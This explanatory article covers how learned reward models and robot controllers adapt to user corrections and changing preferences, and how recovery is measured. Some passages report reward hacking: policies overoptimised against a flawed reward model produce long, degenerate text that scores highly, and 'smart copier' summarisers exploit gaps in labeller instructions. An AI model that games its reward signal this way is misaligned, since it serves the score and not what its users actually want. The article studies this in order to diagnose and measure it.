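# How learned reward models respond to user corrections and changing objectives

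## What a reward model learns and what can make it wrong

A reward model is a function, learned from human feedback, that scores an AI system's behaviour by how well it is likely to match what a person wants. Engineers use one when nobody can write the goal as a formula. A chess program does not need one because the rules define winning, but no rule defines a good summary of a long email thread or the right way for a robot arm to carry coffee past a laptop. People can still pick the better of two summaries or push the arm back on course, and a reward model turns many such judgements into a score that a computer can optimise.

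The reward model's score approximates the true objective, which is what the person wants. The score can differ from that objective because the model was wrong from the start or because the person's wishes have since changed. In both cases the person will object to what the system does, and the objection may sound the same.

### The feedback loop

The policy is the part of the system that chooses actions or writes text. In the usual arrangement, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the policy's behaviour, the judgements train a reward model, and the reward model's scores train the policy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. They collected pairs of summaries of the same post, asked paid labellers which was better, and fitted a reward model to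 predict the labellers' choices. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring summaries more probable. They could then collect new pairs with the improved policy and repeat the process.

They trained the policy on the reward model's score minus a penalty that grows as the policy's choice of words departs from that of the model they started with. The penalty was meant partly to stop the policy from producing text so different from the reward model's training data that the reward model's scores mean little.

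One reason to collect comparisons instead of numerical ratings is that people struggle to give consistent fine-grained numbers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found this in early trials, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and also found that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers on synthetic tasks. Other human behavior can be evidence too. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats nearly everything a person does to a robot as a choice among options, made more or less in line with one underlying reward. For example, hitting the off switch is also a comparison, because the person has chosen stopping over continuing.

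Developers now use other training signals alongside learned reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes two: preference labels from another AI model instead of people, and automatic checkers that mark an answer right or wrong, which suit mathematics and coding. These checkers don't measure tone, style or helpfulness, so developers still need some model of human preference for those qualities.

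### Weighted features and neural networks

The simplest reward model is a weighted sum. An engineer lists the features of the task that might matter, measures each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system learns how much weight each deserves. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use this form for a robot arm that carries a coffee mug to a table:

$$r = \theta_1 \phi_1 + \theta_2 \phi_2 + \dots$$

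Here each φ is a feature, such as how upright the mug is or how close it stays to the table, and each θ is its weight. (They also subtract a term for human effort, since nobody wants to steer the arm all day.)

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum in which uprightness has weight 3 and closeness to the table has weight 1. A high, steady path with feature values of 0.9 for uprightness and 0.2 for closeness scores 2.9, and a low, tilted path with values of 0.5 and 0.9 scores 2.4, so the robot takes the high one. If a push from the user raises the weight on closeness to 3, the scores become 3.3 and 4.2, and the robot switches to the low path. The new weight also applies in situations where the user gave no correction. Losey and colleagues point out that a robot that learns to stay closer to one table will also stay closer to a second table. However, a weighted sum can only represent concerns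 that are on the engineer's list.

Feedback can also leave part of the reward undetermined. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a small grid world with three features: walking on a rug, getting it dirty, and reaching a goal. One comparison between two paths rules out half of all possible weightings of these features, those in which walking on the rug is good. It gives no information about the goal's weight, because both paths reach the goal.

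For language, nobody can list the features in advance, so the second form of reward model is a neural network. Stiennon and colleagues took a language model already trained to summarise and added a final layer that outputs a single number, the score. To connect scores with human choices they used the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the network gives summaries A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

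$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two summaries with equal scores each have a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 point gives the higher-scoring summary 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual choice. It is about 0.1 if the preferred summary led by 2.2 points and about 2.3 if it trailed by 2.2, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the adjustments.

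The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 5.2 and 3 therefore give the same prediction as 102.2 and 100, and comparisons alone cannot determine which pair is right. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. A single score is therefore not a probability that a response is correct, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step before using it as one. The two forms are also more closely related than they look. Liu and colleagues note that when the reward is a weighted sum, fitting it to comparisons reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features.

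*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Training makes each preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The implicit reward for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under a fixed reference model, multiplied by a constant.

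### One complaint, three causes

Suppose an assistant writes a daily summary of a busy project's email for one manager, and has learned from her ratings of earlier summaries. One morning she replies that the summary is too long.

The reward model may have been wrong, giving too much credit for length when the user always wanted short summaries. This happens in practice. Longer summaries tend to cover more, so length does help predict what people like. In one set of news summaries that Stiennon and colleagues tested, picking the longer of two matched a labeller's choice 62.4% of the time. But a reward model can rely too heavily on length. The same researchers had people improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked whether their larger reward model preferred the improved version. Over all edits it did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for human evaluators. On edits that shortened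 the summary, the figures were 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people, a gap that the average over all edits almost completely hides.

Sometimes the error starts earlier, in the questions people were asked. Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but didn't tell them to penalise copying. The resulting policies, which they call "smart copiers", copied whole sentences from the source, and the labellers liked the results. Feedback that exposes either kind of error is a correction if the true objective hasn't changed.

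The manager's wishes may also have changed. In spring she read the summaries at her desk and wanted every detail, but now she reads them on her phone between meetings. The reward model was right in spring, and her ratings then were honest reports of what she wanted. This is a change in objective, usually called preference drift when it happens gradually. Losey and colleagues note that users' objectives can differ from task to task and even from day to day. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing alignment techniques represent a person by a single reward function that never changes. They give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Better data would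 not settle which request the assistant should follow. The manager's case is easier because her present wishes clearly should count.

The remaining possibility is that the manager and the reward model's scores for familiar summaries have not changed, but the policy now writes something unfamiliar. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including kinds of text that nobody ever rated, for which the score is a guess. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to covariate shift, where a model receives inputs distributed differently from those it learned on. Liu and colleagues stress that good accuracy on the rated examples does not prevent the problem, because optimisation favours text that the reward model scores far too highly. When Stiennon and colleagues deliberately trained a policy too hard on an early reward model, the summaries came out "clearly long, low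 quality, and full of idiosyncrasies". Whatever the subject of the post, the policy produced the same misspelt stock phrases and a closing plea for help. This is called overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while performance on the true objective falls.

The first and last of these causes overlap. A mild bias towards length, tolerable on ordinary summaries, can lead the policy to produce text unlike any that people rated. The first cause produces errors on the kind of text people had already rated, while the last produces them only on text outside that range.

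### What to do with the old ratings

The distinction matters when deciding what to do with the data already collected. If the manager's wishes have not changed and the reward model was wrong about them, her old ratings are still evidence about the right objective, so they should be kept and the model refit with the correction added. Ratings gathered under bad instructions, such as instructions that ignored copying, are an exception, and people may need to redo them. If her wishes have changed, her old ratings on length now train the model toward the wrong objective and should count for less. If the policy has started producing a new kind of text, the old ratings are sound but don't cover it, so people need to rate the new text and add those ratings to the old ones.

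Misjudging whether the manager's wishes have changed can cause serious errors. Suppose she chose the long summary in 1,000 old comparisons and the short one in 50 new ones. A Bradley–Terry model that sees only length and weighs all 1,050 equally will predict that she prefers the long summary about 95% of the time. She would have to choose the short summary another 950 times to bring the prediction to 50%. Discounting the old data fixes this, but if her wishes have not changed, the same discount throws away good evidence, including what she taught the system about accuracy and tone.

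*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) studies classifiers on data streams, outside preference learning, and compares changes in the rule linking inputs to labels with changes in the inputs alone. On one stream where the rule changed, retraining on recent data raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862. On a stream where only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 0.894 to 0.896. Detectors that track only rising errors cannot distinguish the two kinds of change, since errors can rise in both. Oda's classifiers were still correct on the shifted inputs, whereas reward models are often wrong on bizarre text. That case looks more like the one Oda labels "incomparable", in which old and new inputs barely overlap and the sensible response is to gather data.

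Showing the manager some of the old pairs again can help identify the cause of her complaint. If she reverses her earlier choices, her objective has probably changed. If she repeats them but the reward model ranks the pairs differently, the model was wrong. If the model's rankings match hers on the old pairs but not on this week's summaries, the policy is probably producing summaries unlike the ones that were rated. The test needs more than a handful of pairs because human judgement is noisy. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so one reversed choice is weak evidence that her objective has changed.

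### Static and interactive reward learning

In static reward learning, developers fit the reward model once to a fixed dataset, freeze it, and train the policy on its scores. Feedback that arrives later has no effect until someone starts a new round of training. In interactive reward learning, new feedback updates the reward model while the policy is still in training or in use.

"Interactive" covers a wide range of update speeds. At the fast end, Losey and colleagues' robot revises its weights when pushed and changes the rest of that movement. When Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting data during policy training, they fitted the reward model before training and refitted it 19 times during it. At the slow end, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models and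 policies roughly once a week, using each new policy to collect the next batch of comparisons from crowdworkers. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports the same weekly schedule for Meta's Llama 2.

The literature's vocabulary is inconsistent. Stiennon and colleagues call their procedure "offline", but they alternated between collecting large batches of new comparisons and retraining on everything gathered so far. Their procedure is therefore interactive in the sense used here, though slow.

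Unlike the static approach, updating the reward model during training makes the policy learn from a changing reward (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Behaviour that scored high earlier in training may score low later, so the policy has to stay adaptable enough to follow the change, for instance by keeping its learning rate above zero.

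## How recovery after a correction is measured

A system that learns from every complaint may still take weeks to recover, or may correct the length of its summaries but make them less accurate. Researchers measure recovery by scoring the system's behaviour in each round after a change and reducing the resulting curve to a few numbers. Which of two systems did better can depend on which number is used.

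Suppose two learners, A and B, write summaries for a manager who has just switched from wanting long summaries to wanting short ones. A simulation scores each round against her new preference, and the highest possible score is 0.80. A learner's regret is the gap between 0.80 and its score, added up over the rounds.

| Round | A's score | B's score | A's regret so far | B's regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
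| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

### Drop, recovery time and final gap

The immediate drop is the last score before the change minus the first score after it. If both learners scored 0.78 before, A drops by 0.18 and B by 0.48. Neither has had much new feedback by then, so the drop mostly reflects how well the old behaviour suits the new objective. A learner that scored low beforehand also has less room to drop. The measure suits objective changes better than corrections. If the reward model was wrong all along, the summaries were already too long before the manager complained, and the update caused any drop after her correction.

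Recovery time is the first round in which the score reaches a chosen fraction c of the best score s*:

$$\tau = \min\{t : s_t \ge c\, s^*\}$$

With c at 90%, the target is 0.72, which B reaches in round 4 and A never reaches. With c at 80%, the target is 0.64, and both reach it in round 3. With c at 75%, A reaches the target in round 1 and B in round 3. Because the choice of c changes which learner recovers first, researchers need to fix it before they see the curves. They also need a rule for learners that never reach the target, because averaging only over those that do makes a method look faster than it is. A learner can also reach the target by chance in a single round, so it is safer to require several rounds in a row.

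The final gap is the best score minus the last one, 0.10 for A and 0.02 for B. It does not reflect earlier rounds, including B's very poor start, and it is final only if the learner has stopped improving. B has levelled off, but A is still gaining 0.02 a round.

*Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split in a simulation of a household robot that helps a person put objects away. The person's preferences changed without warning after 10 of 20 episodes. The paper's method, BLR-HAC, uses a large neural network to set the starting weights of a small linear model, which then learns from each correction. BLR-HAC had the smallest drop in performance after the change of the three methods compared. But in the largest environment, with 25 objects and 25 locations, a transformer (the type of network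 behind current language models) that kept training on the new data recovered faster.

That result measures time in episodes. The transformer's updates took about 400 million arithmetic operations, whereas the linear model's took 1,250, two for each pairing of an object with a location. If the robot has to wait while it computes, the method that needs fewer episodes could still take longer.

### Regret and the choice of window

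Regret since the change combines the depth of the slump with its length:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (s^* - s_t)$$

After six rounds, A has slightly lower total regret than B (0.90 against 0.93), and after three its lead is much larger (0.54 against 0.85). If both learners stay at their last scores for a seventh round, B has the lower total, 0.95 against 1.00. If A instead keeps gaining 0.02 a round until it reaches 0.80, while B stays at 0.78, B has the lower total from round 7 to round 14, and A does from round 15 onwards. None of these windows is wrong, since a short one suits a user who will abandon the assistant after a bad week and a long one suits a user who will keep it for years. But a researcher who chooses the window after seeing the curves can determine which learner appears better.

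The sum also doesn't show how the loss is spread across rounds. More than half of B's total loss comes from a single round. This hardly matters for summaries, but for a robot carrying hot coffee, one terrible round may be worse than six mediocre ones.

A single best score works when the objective changes once. If it keeps moving, the benchmark has to move with it. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, analyse this in a bandit problem, named after slot machines, where a learner repeatedly picks one of K options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. Dynamic regret is

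$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu_t^* - \mu_t^{\pi}\right)$$

where μ* is the expected reward of the best option in that round and μ with a superscript π is that of the learner's choice. Suppose long summaries are worth 0.8 and short ones 0.4 for 50 rounds, and then the values swap for another 50. Always writing long summaries earns 60, and so does always writing short ones, so a learner that never adapts has no regret against the best single choice. Against the best choice in each round, which earns 80, its regret is 20. After a correction the two benchmarks agree, since the true objective has not moved.

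No learner can keep dynamic regret low if rewards may change without limit. Besbes and colleagues therefore cap the total change with a variation budget:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \left|\mu_t^k - \mu_{t+1}^k\right| \le V_T$$

Each step uses up budget equal to the largest change in any option's expected reward. The swap above uses 0.4, as would forty shifts of 0.01. With this budget, the lowest worst-case regret that any learner can guarantee grows roughly as (K·V_T)^{1/3}·T^{2/3}, compared with √T when rewards don't change. If the period is eight times as long and the budget stays the same, this regret quadruples and the average loss per round halves. If the budget grows in proportion to time, so does the regret, and the average loss per round does not fall.

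The extra loss comes from having to choose how much old data to keep, since old observations reduce noise but may be out of date. The worst case in the proof splits time into batches and picks a new best option at random for each. That option's advantage is too small for any learner to detect reliably before the batch ends. A real user whose wishes drift in one direction should be easier to follow.

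Doing well while preferences are stable can also make a learner worse at detecting change. Zhang (2026) proves this in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* for a family of noise-free problems in which one option improves. A tighter limit on regret while nothing changes leads to larger worst-case regret after the improvement, because an option can improve while the learner isn't choosing it, and trying it to check means giving up reward. Regret after a change therefore means little without the same learner's regret in a run where nothing changed.

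### Retention and the user's effort

Every score so far can improve while the system forgets things the user still wants. Retention can be measured on the set U of comparisons whose right answer has not changed:

$$\Delta_U = \text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}(U) - \text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}(U)$$

If the manager's reward model correctly ranked 90% of the pairs about factual accuracy before it learned her new length preference, and 81% afterwards, it lost nine percentage points. Measuring this loss requires knowing which preferences stayed the same, which is easy in a simulation and hard with a real person.

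An average over all users can hide this kind of loss. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, used 1,500 people's ratings of answers from 21 language models. They simulated a change of mind by inverting the ratings of half the people, so that each of those people's favourite answer became their lowest rated. Their method, PEARL, explores more for users whose ratings it has started to mispredict. It scored 0.641, compared with 0.601 for a greedy baseline that kept learning but always chose the answer with the highest predicted rating.

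For the half of users whose ratings had flipped, average regret was 0.227 with PEARL and 0.355 with the greedy baseline. For the other half, it was 0.240 with PEARL and 0.190 with the baseline. PEARL's four-point average reduction in regret combines a reduction of about 13 points for the first group with an increase of 5 points for the second. The increase could come from forgetting or from the extra exploration. Elsewhere, the paper describes the difference for unflipped users as near zero, which doesn't fit these figures.

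Recovery also takes effort from the user. The obvious measure of that effort is the number of corrections, with a separate count of those that only repair the effect of an earlier one. Losey and colleagues simulated a clumsy user who tended to pull the robot's cup towards their own body while trying to lower it. A robot that adjusted all its weights after each push needed corrections during an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for a robot that adjusted one weight at a time. The clumsy pulls had taught the first robot to put weight on its distance from the person, which the user then had to undo.

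In a study with 12 human participants, Losey and colleagues counted the updates that moved a weight in the wrong direction and asked people whether "my corrections were just meant to fix the effect of previous corrections". Adjusting one weight at a time did better on both measures, but total force and total time spent pushing did not differ significantly. Measuring only force and time would therefore not have shown the difference in how often people had to undo the effects of earlier corrections. A low number of corrections can also be misleading, because a user who has given up makes none.

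### Scoring the reward model itself

Testing a policy shows whether the whole system works, but a policy can pass the test even when the reward model is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a reward model that ranks them A, C, B. The policy correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the worst option. A policy can also fail the test because the training algorithm optimised a correct reward model poorly. Researchers therefore also test the reward model directly.

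For language models, the usual measure is accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is the share of pairs kept out of training for which the reward model scores the person's choice higher. After the objective changes, the test needs new pairs, or a model that still follows the old objective will score better than it should. Accuracy also counts every pair equally, however rare or serious the mistake. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that it covers only the kind of data in the test set.

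When the reward is a weighted sum, researchers can compare the learned weights with the true ones. Losey and colleagues used the dot product θ·θ̂, both at the end of the task and averaged over its course. The average captures a dip when a user accidentally teaches the robot the wrong thing and then undoes it, which the final value can miss. They could do this only because they had told participants what to want. A plain dot product also rises when the learned weights all double, although the robot's behaviour stays the same. Dividing by the lengths of both sets of weights gives the cosine, which avoids this:

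$$\cos(\theta, \hat\theta) = \frac{\theta \cdot \hat\theta}{\|\theta\|\,\|\hat\theta\|}$$

Neural networks have no such list of weights to compare, and comparing their scores directly goes wrong because very different scores can recommend the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving. Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) removes both differences before it compares anything. It begins by adjusting each reward function R:

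$$R_{\text{adj}}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,\bigl(m(s') - M\bigr)$$

Here action a takes the system from state s to state s′, and γ discounts later rewards. The term m(s) is the average reward for leaving s by a random action to a random next state, and M is the average of m over randomly drawn states. Together these averages cancel any bonus for merely being in a state. The next step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a broad sample of moves, and convert it to a distance:

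$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for rewards that always have the same best policies, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising the wrong reward is at most 16K‖R‖/(1−γ) times this distance, where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the rewards and K is larger when the sample covers the best policies' moves poorly. When γ is 0.99, 16/(1−γ) is already 1,600, so the guarantee is loose and the practical case for EPIC rests more on experiments.

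The distance is also usable when the true reward is impractical to query often. If a stand-in is known to be within ε of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε. A gold reward model could serve as the stand-in for language tasks if someone could establish ε.

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound depends on the size of the reward numbers, when what matters is the share of the attainable reward that a policy loses. Their successor, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), takes account of how the environment works. If two rewards differ only in how they divide the same average reward among an action's possible outcomes, STARC treats them as equal. It then scales each adjusted reward to a standard size and measures the distance d between them. If the learned reward R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,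 then under the true reward R₁

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1,R_2)$$

J₁ is the total reward a policy earns under R₁, and U is a constant. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance guarantees that some change of policy substantially lowers the reward under R₁ without lowering it under R₂. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the distance's correlation with regret was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

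STARC is harder to estimate in continuous environments. On a simulated two-joint arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and an equivalent one was 0.90 instead of 0, because sampling noise can only increase the estimate. The estimates still ranked the test rewards correctly. The scale also needs careful interpretation. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves the distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, and describes rewards at a distance of 0.5 as roughly unrelated. With ordinary Euclidean distance, however, perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart, as they are in EPIC.

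### Why a more accurate reward model can give a worse policy

A reward model's errors matter for a policy only if they change which behaviour scores highest. For the robot arm that chooses between a high, steady path and a low, tilted one, suppose the user's true weights are 3 for uprightness and 3 for closeness to the table, so that the low path is better. A reward model with learned weights of 3 and 1.6 has a cosine of 0.96 with the true weights, but it scores the high path 3.02 and the low one 2.94, so the robot takes the wrong path. Another model, with learned weights of 1 and 4, scores the low path higher by a wide margin, even though its cosine is 0.86.

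A test can also miss errors in situations it doesn't sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function for a maze task, called Mirage, that matched the true one except near a rarely visited spot, where it gave a higher reward than the goal did. On random movements, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than that of any of the four rewards they had learned from data. But the policy trained on it scored −30.4, against −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. When they added expert movements to the sample, the distance rose to 0.397. A corrected reward model can likewise pass its tests and still lead the policy to an error they didn't cover.

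Policy training adds noise to the measurement. When Gleave and colleagues moved the maze's wall, policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored −5.0. Policies trained on a reward almost twice as close to the true reward scored lower, at −6.3, and those trained on the true reward scored lowest, at −6.6. These are averages over nine runs, so luck may explain part of the gap.

In Losey and colleagues' user study, adjusting one weight at a time produced weights closer to the true ones on the task where two weights started out wrong. But they found no significant overall effect on the regret of the path the robot arm actually took. The user's pushes also shape that path, and they can make up for a poor reward model.

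### When the policy fails to follow a correct update

The policy may also stay the same after the system has correctly learned that a reward changed. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test for this called Local Change Adaptation.

An agent moves around an area with two exits. At first exit T1 pays 4 and exit T2 pays 2, so from almost anywhere the agent should head for T1. Once it has learned this, the pay at T1 falls to 1. For a while the agent starts every run beside T1, behind a one-way passage, so it can discover the fall but cannot revisit the rest of the area. Then it trains across the whole area again. At regular intervals the researchers pause training, place the agent roughly midway between the exits and record the fraction f of runs in which it reaches T2 within a time limit. With Δ training steps between checks,

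$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

A regret of zero means that the agent changed its route everywhere based only on the local change. For example, a household robot would pass if it learned at the kitchen door that the kitchen was closed and then stopped heading there from the bedroom.

In a small grid, a method that learned a model of the environment and replanned completely had zero regret, even when it learned ten times more slowly. Sarsa(λ), which learns the value of actions by trial and error without such a model, had a regret of 14,920. Speed on a single task was a poor guide to adaptation. A method that predicted five steps ahead had less regret than a single-step method when learning the changed task from scratch (34,510 against 42,980), but far more on the LoCA test (34,770 against 1,680), because its predictions relied on the agent behaving as it had before the change.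 On a version of the test with a car on a hill, MuZero, the DeepMind system that mastered Go, chess and Atari games, had a regret of 2,240 at its best setting, which was lower than Sarsa(λ)'s 7,300 but still well short of full adaptation.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, van Seijen and colleagues, 2022) later argued that the size of a non-zero LoCA regret is not very informative. Most methods eventually adapt once the agent can train everywhere again, and their speed depends on exploration and other factors besides planning. The regret also depends on the starting position and the time limit. The paper replaced it with a yes-or-no test, which a method passes if it gets close to the best possible average return both before the change and after it, while the agent sees only the area around T1. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two systems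 that learn to predict their environment from images, adapted poorly. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) uses the same criterion and gives the agent no signal that anything has changed.

Ranking methods by average return would not have shown which ones had adapted. In Wan and colleagues' grid experiment, Sarsa(λ) outscored two of the planning methods after the change without adapting. It kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1, while those two planners moved back and forth and mostly collected nothing.

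### What a study should report

Results from different studies are hard to compare because the changes differ so much. Newman and colleagues switch to a random new preference, while Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy turn favourites into least favourites for a quarter, half or three quarters of users. The *PEARL* paper does give readers a good deal to work with, including recovery curves, a condition with no change (0.681 for PEARL, 0.684 for the greedy baseline) and a mathematical bound on the cost of each change. It also reports how much of the distance from random choice to the best possible choice each method covers:

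$$\frac{s - s_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{random}}}$$

With half the users flipped, PEARL covers 29.7% and the greedy baseline 17.7%. With three quarters flipped, a frozen model scores 0.480, below the 0.537 for random choice, so its share is negative, at about −17%. The changes are simulated and nobody has to correct anything, so the results don't measure the user's effort.

At a minimum, a study should publish the whole score curve, from before the change until it flattens, along with the best attainable score and how the researchers obtained it. Readers can then compute the drop, recovery time or regret over any window they choose. The study also needs a control run with no change, and separate scores for the preferences that changed and those that did not. Researchers should test the reward model on fresh comparisons that include the updated policy's own output, since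 a false recovery would show up there. If people give the feedback, the study should report how many corrections they made and how many of those undid earlier ones. It should also state whether the objective changed or the reward model was wrong from the start, because the old ratings should be treated differently in each case.

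## Learning from a user's direct corrections of behaviour

Robots that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the standard method, the arm yields like a spring and returns to its old path when the person lets go, so it keeps making the mistake the person was trying to correct. Losey and colleagues' robot instead treats the push as evidence about what the user wants and changes the rest of its movement. Andrea Bajcsy, Losey and others published an early version of the method in 2017.

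Ten people tried both kinds of robot, correcting an arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or passed it over a laptop. When the robot learned from their pushes, they used less force, spent less time pushing and got a path closer to the one they wanted. They rated its understanding of their wishes at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the springy robot, but did not find it more predictable (4.7 compared with 4.9). One participant said that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode".

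### From a push to a new plan

The robot starts with estimated weights θ̂ and plans the path that scores highest under them. Call this planned path ξ_r, and let Φ(ξ) be the list of feature totals along a path ξ. When the user pushes, the robot has to guess what whole path they would have preferred, although the push moved the arm at only one moment. It bends the plan:

$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U$$

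U contains the push at the moment it happened and zeros everywhere else, and μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix A ties each point to its neighbours, so a whole stretch of the path curves smoothly while the start and the end stay where they were. The robot then compares the features of the corrected and planned paths and adjusts its weights:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \alpha\,\Delta\Phi, \qquad \Delta\Phi = \Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)$$

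A feature gains weight if the push increased its value and loses weight if the push decreased it. The step size α controls how much the weights change. The robot then plans again with the new weights and repeats the cycle if the user is still pushing. In a simulated task, it avoided a laptop on its own after four corrections, while a robot that bent its path at each push without learning weights needed more corrections.

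The new plan starts at the original starting point, even though the arm has already moved away from it. If every plan began at the arm's current position, the arm would never resist a push, and the user couldn't feel whether the arm's plan now matched their own.

Losey and colleagues derive this rule by simplifying a much harder problem, in which the robot would track the probability of every possible set of weights. They keep only the most probable set. They assume that a corrected path is more likely the more reward it gains over the plan, and that the true weights lie somewhere near the initial ones, θ̂₀. The most probable weights after several pushes then maximise

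$$\sum_t \theta \cdot \Delta\Phi_t - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\,\|\theta - \hat\theta_0\|^2$$

and the solution is θ̂₀ plus α times the sum of all the feature differences, which is the same rule applied push by push. So α also expresses how wrong the robot expects its initial weights to be. And every push counts equally, however old it is. That suits a correction, since the true objective has not moved, but a user who changes their mind has to outweigh their own earlier pushes (BLR-HAC uses a similar update to follow a changed preference).

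Losey and colleagues could check the effect of the simplifications in only one case, where a single weight could take just two values and a fuller calculation was feasible. The fast rule did only slightly worse, with a normalised regret of 0.62 compared with 0.55 for the fuller calculation.

### What a push is evidence of

The update comes from coactive learning, a framework by Shivaswamy and Joachims in which a system proposes something, the user returns a slightly better version, and the system shifts its weights by the difference in features between the two versions. Their algorithm, the Preference Perceptron, matches the robot's rule when the user corrects a single point on the path. The correction only has to be an improvement, which helps with a robot arm because most people can make a bad path somewhat better even though few can steer seven joints along the best possible one.

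Jeon and colleagues read more into a push. On their account the person chose it from all the pushes they could have made. Each possible push Δq leads to a bent path, and the person picks paths with more reward more often:

$$P(\Delta q) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, r(\xi_r + A^{-1}\Delta q)\right)}{\sum_{\Delta q'} \exp\left(\beta\, r(\xi_r + A^{-1}\Delta q')\right)}$$

A β of zero describes someone who pushes at random, and a large β describes someone who nearly always finds the best push. Under this model, the size of a push is informative as well as its direction. If someone moves a cup 10 centimetres away from a laptop, that is evidence that 10 is better than 30 as well as better than none, whereas coactive learning infers only that 10 is better than none. The robot's fast rule loses most of this extra information because it replaces the sum over all possible pushes with an approximation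 based on the planned path.

The robot also has to guess which pushes the user could have made, since it can't observe them all. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. For instance, if a user pushes the arm only a little because they can't reach any further, the robot may conclude that they wanted to move it only that far.

### Unintended learning

Suppose the arm is carrying a mug too high and the user pushes it down. The push raises the path's closeness to the table by 0.8, but it also tilts the mug, which lowers uprightness by 0.2. With a step size of 0.5, updating all the weights adds 0.4 to the weight on closeness to the table and subtracts 0.1 from the weight on uprightness. Losey and colleagues call the second change unintended learning, because the user didn't mean to correct uprightness.

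The robot from earlier gave uprightness a weight of 3 and closeness to the table a weight of 1, so it preferred a high, steady path to a low, tilted one. Two pushes like this change the weights to 2.8 and 1.8, and the robot switches to the low path, as the user wanted. But the pushes also lower the weight on uprightness, which is easy to miss, and the lower weight applies to every later path, including those where nobody is there to correct the robot.

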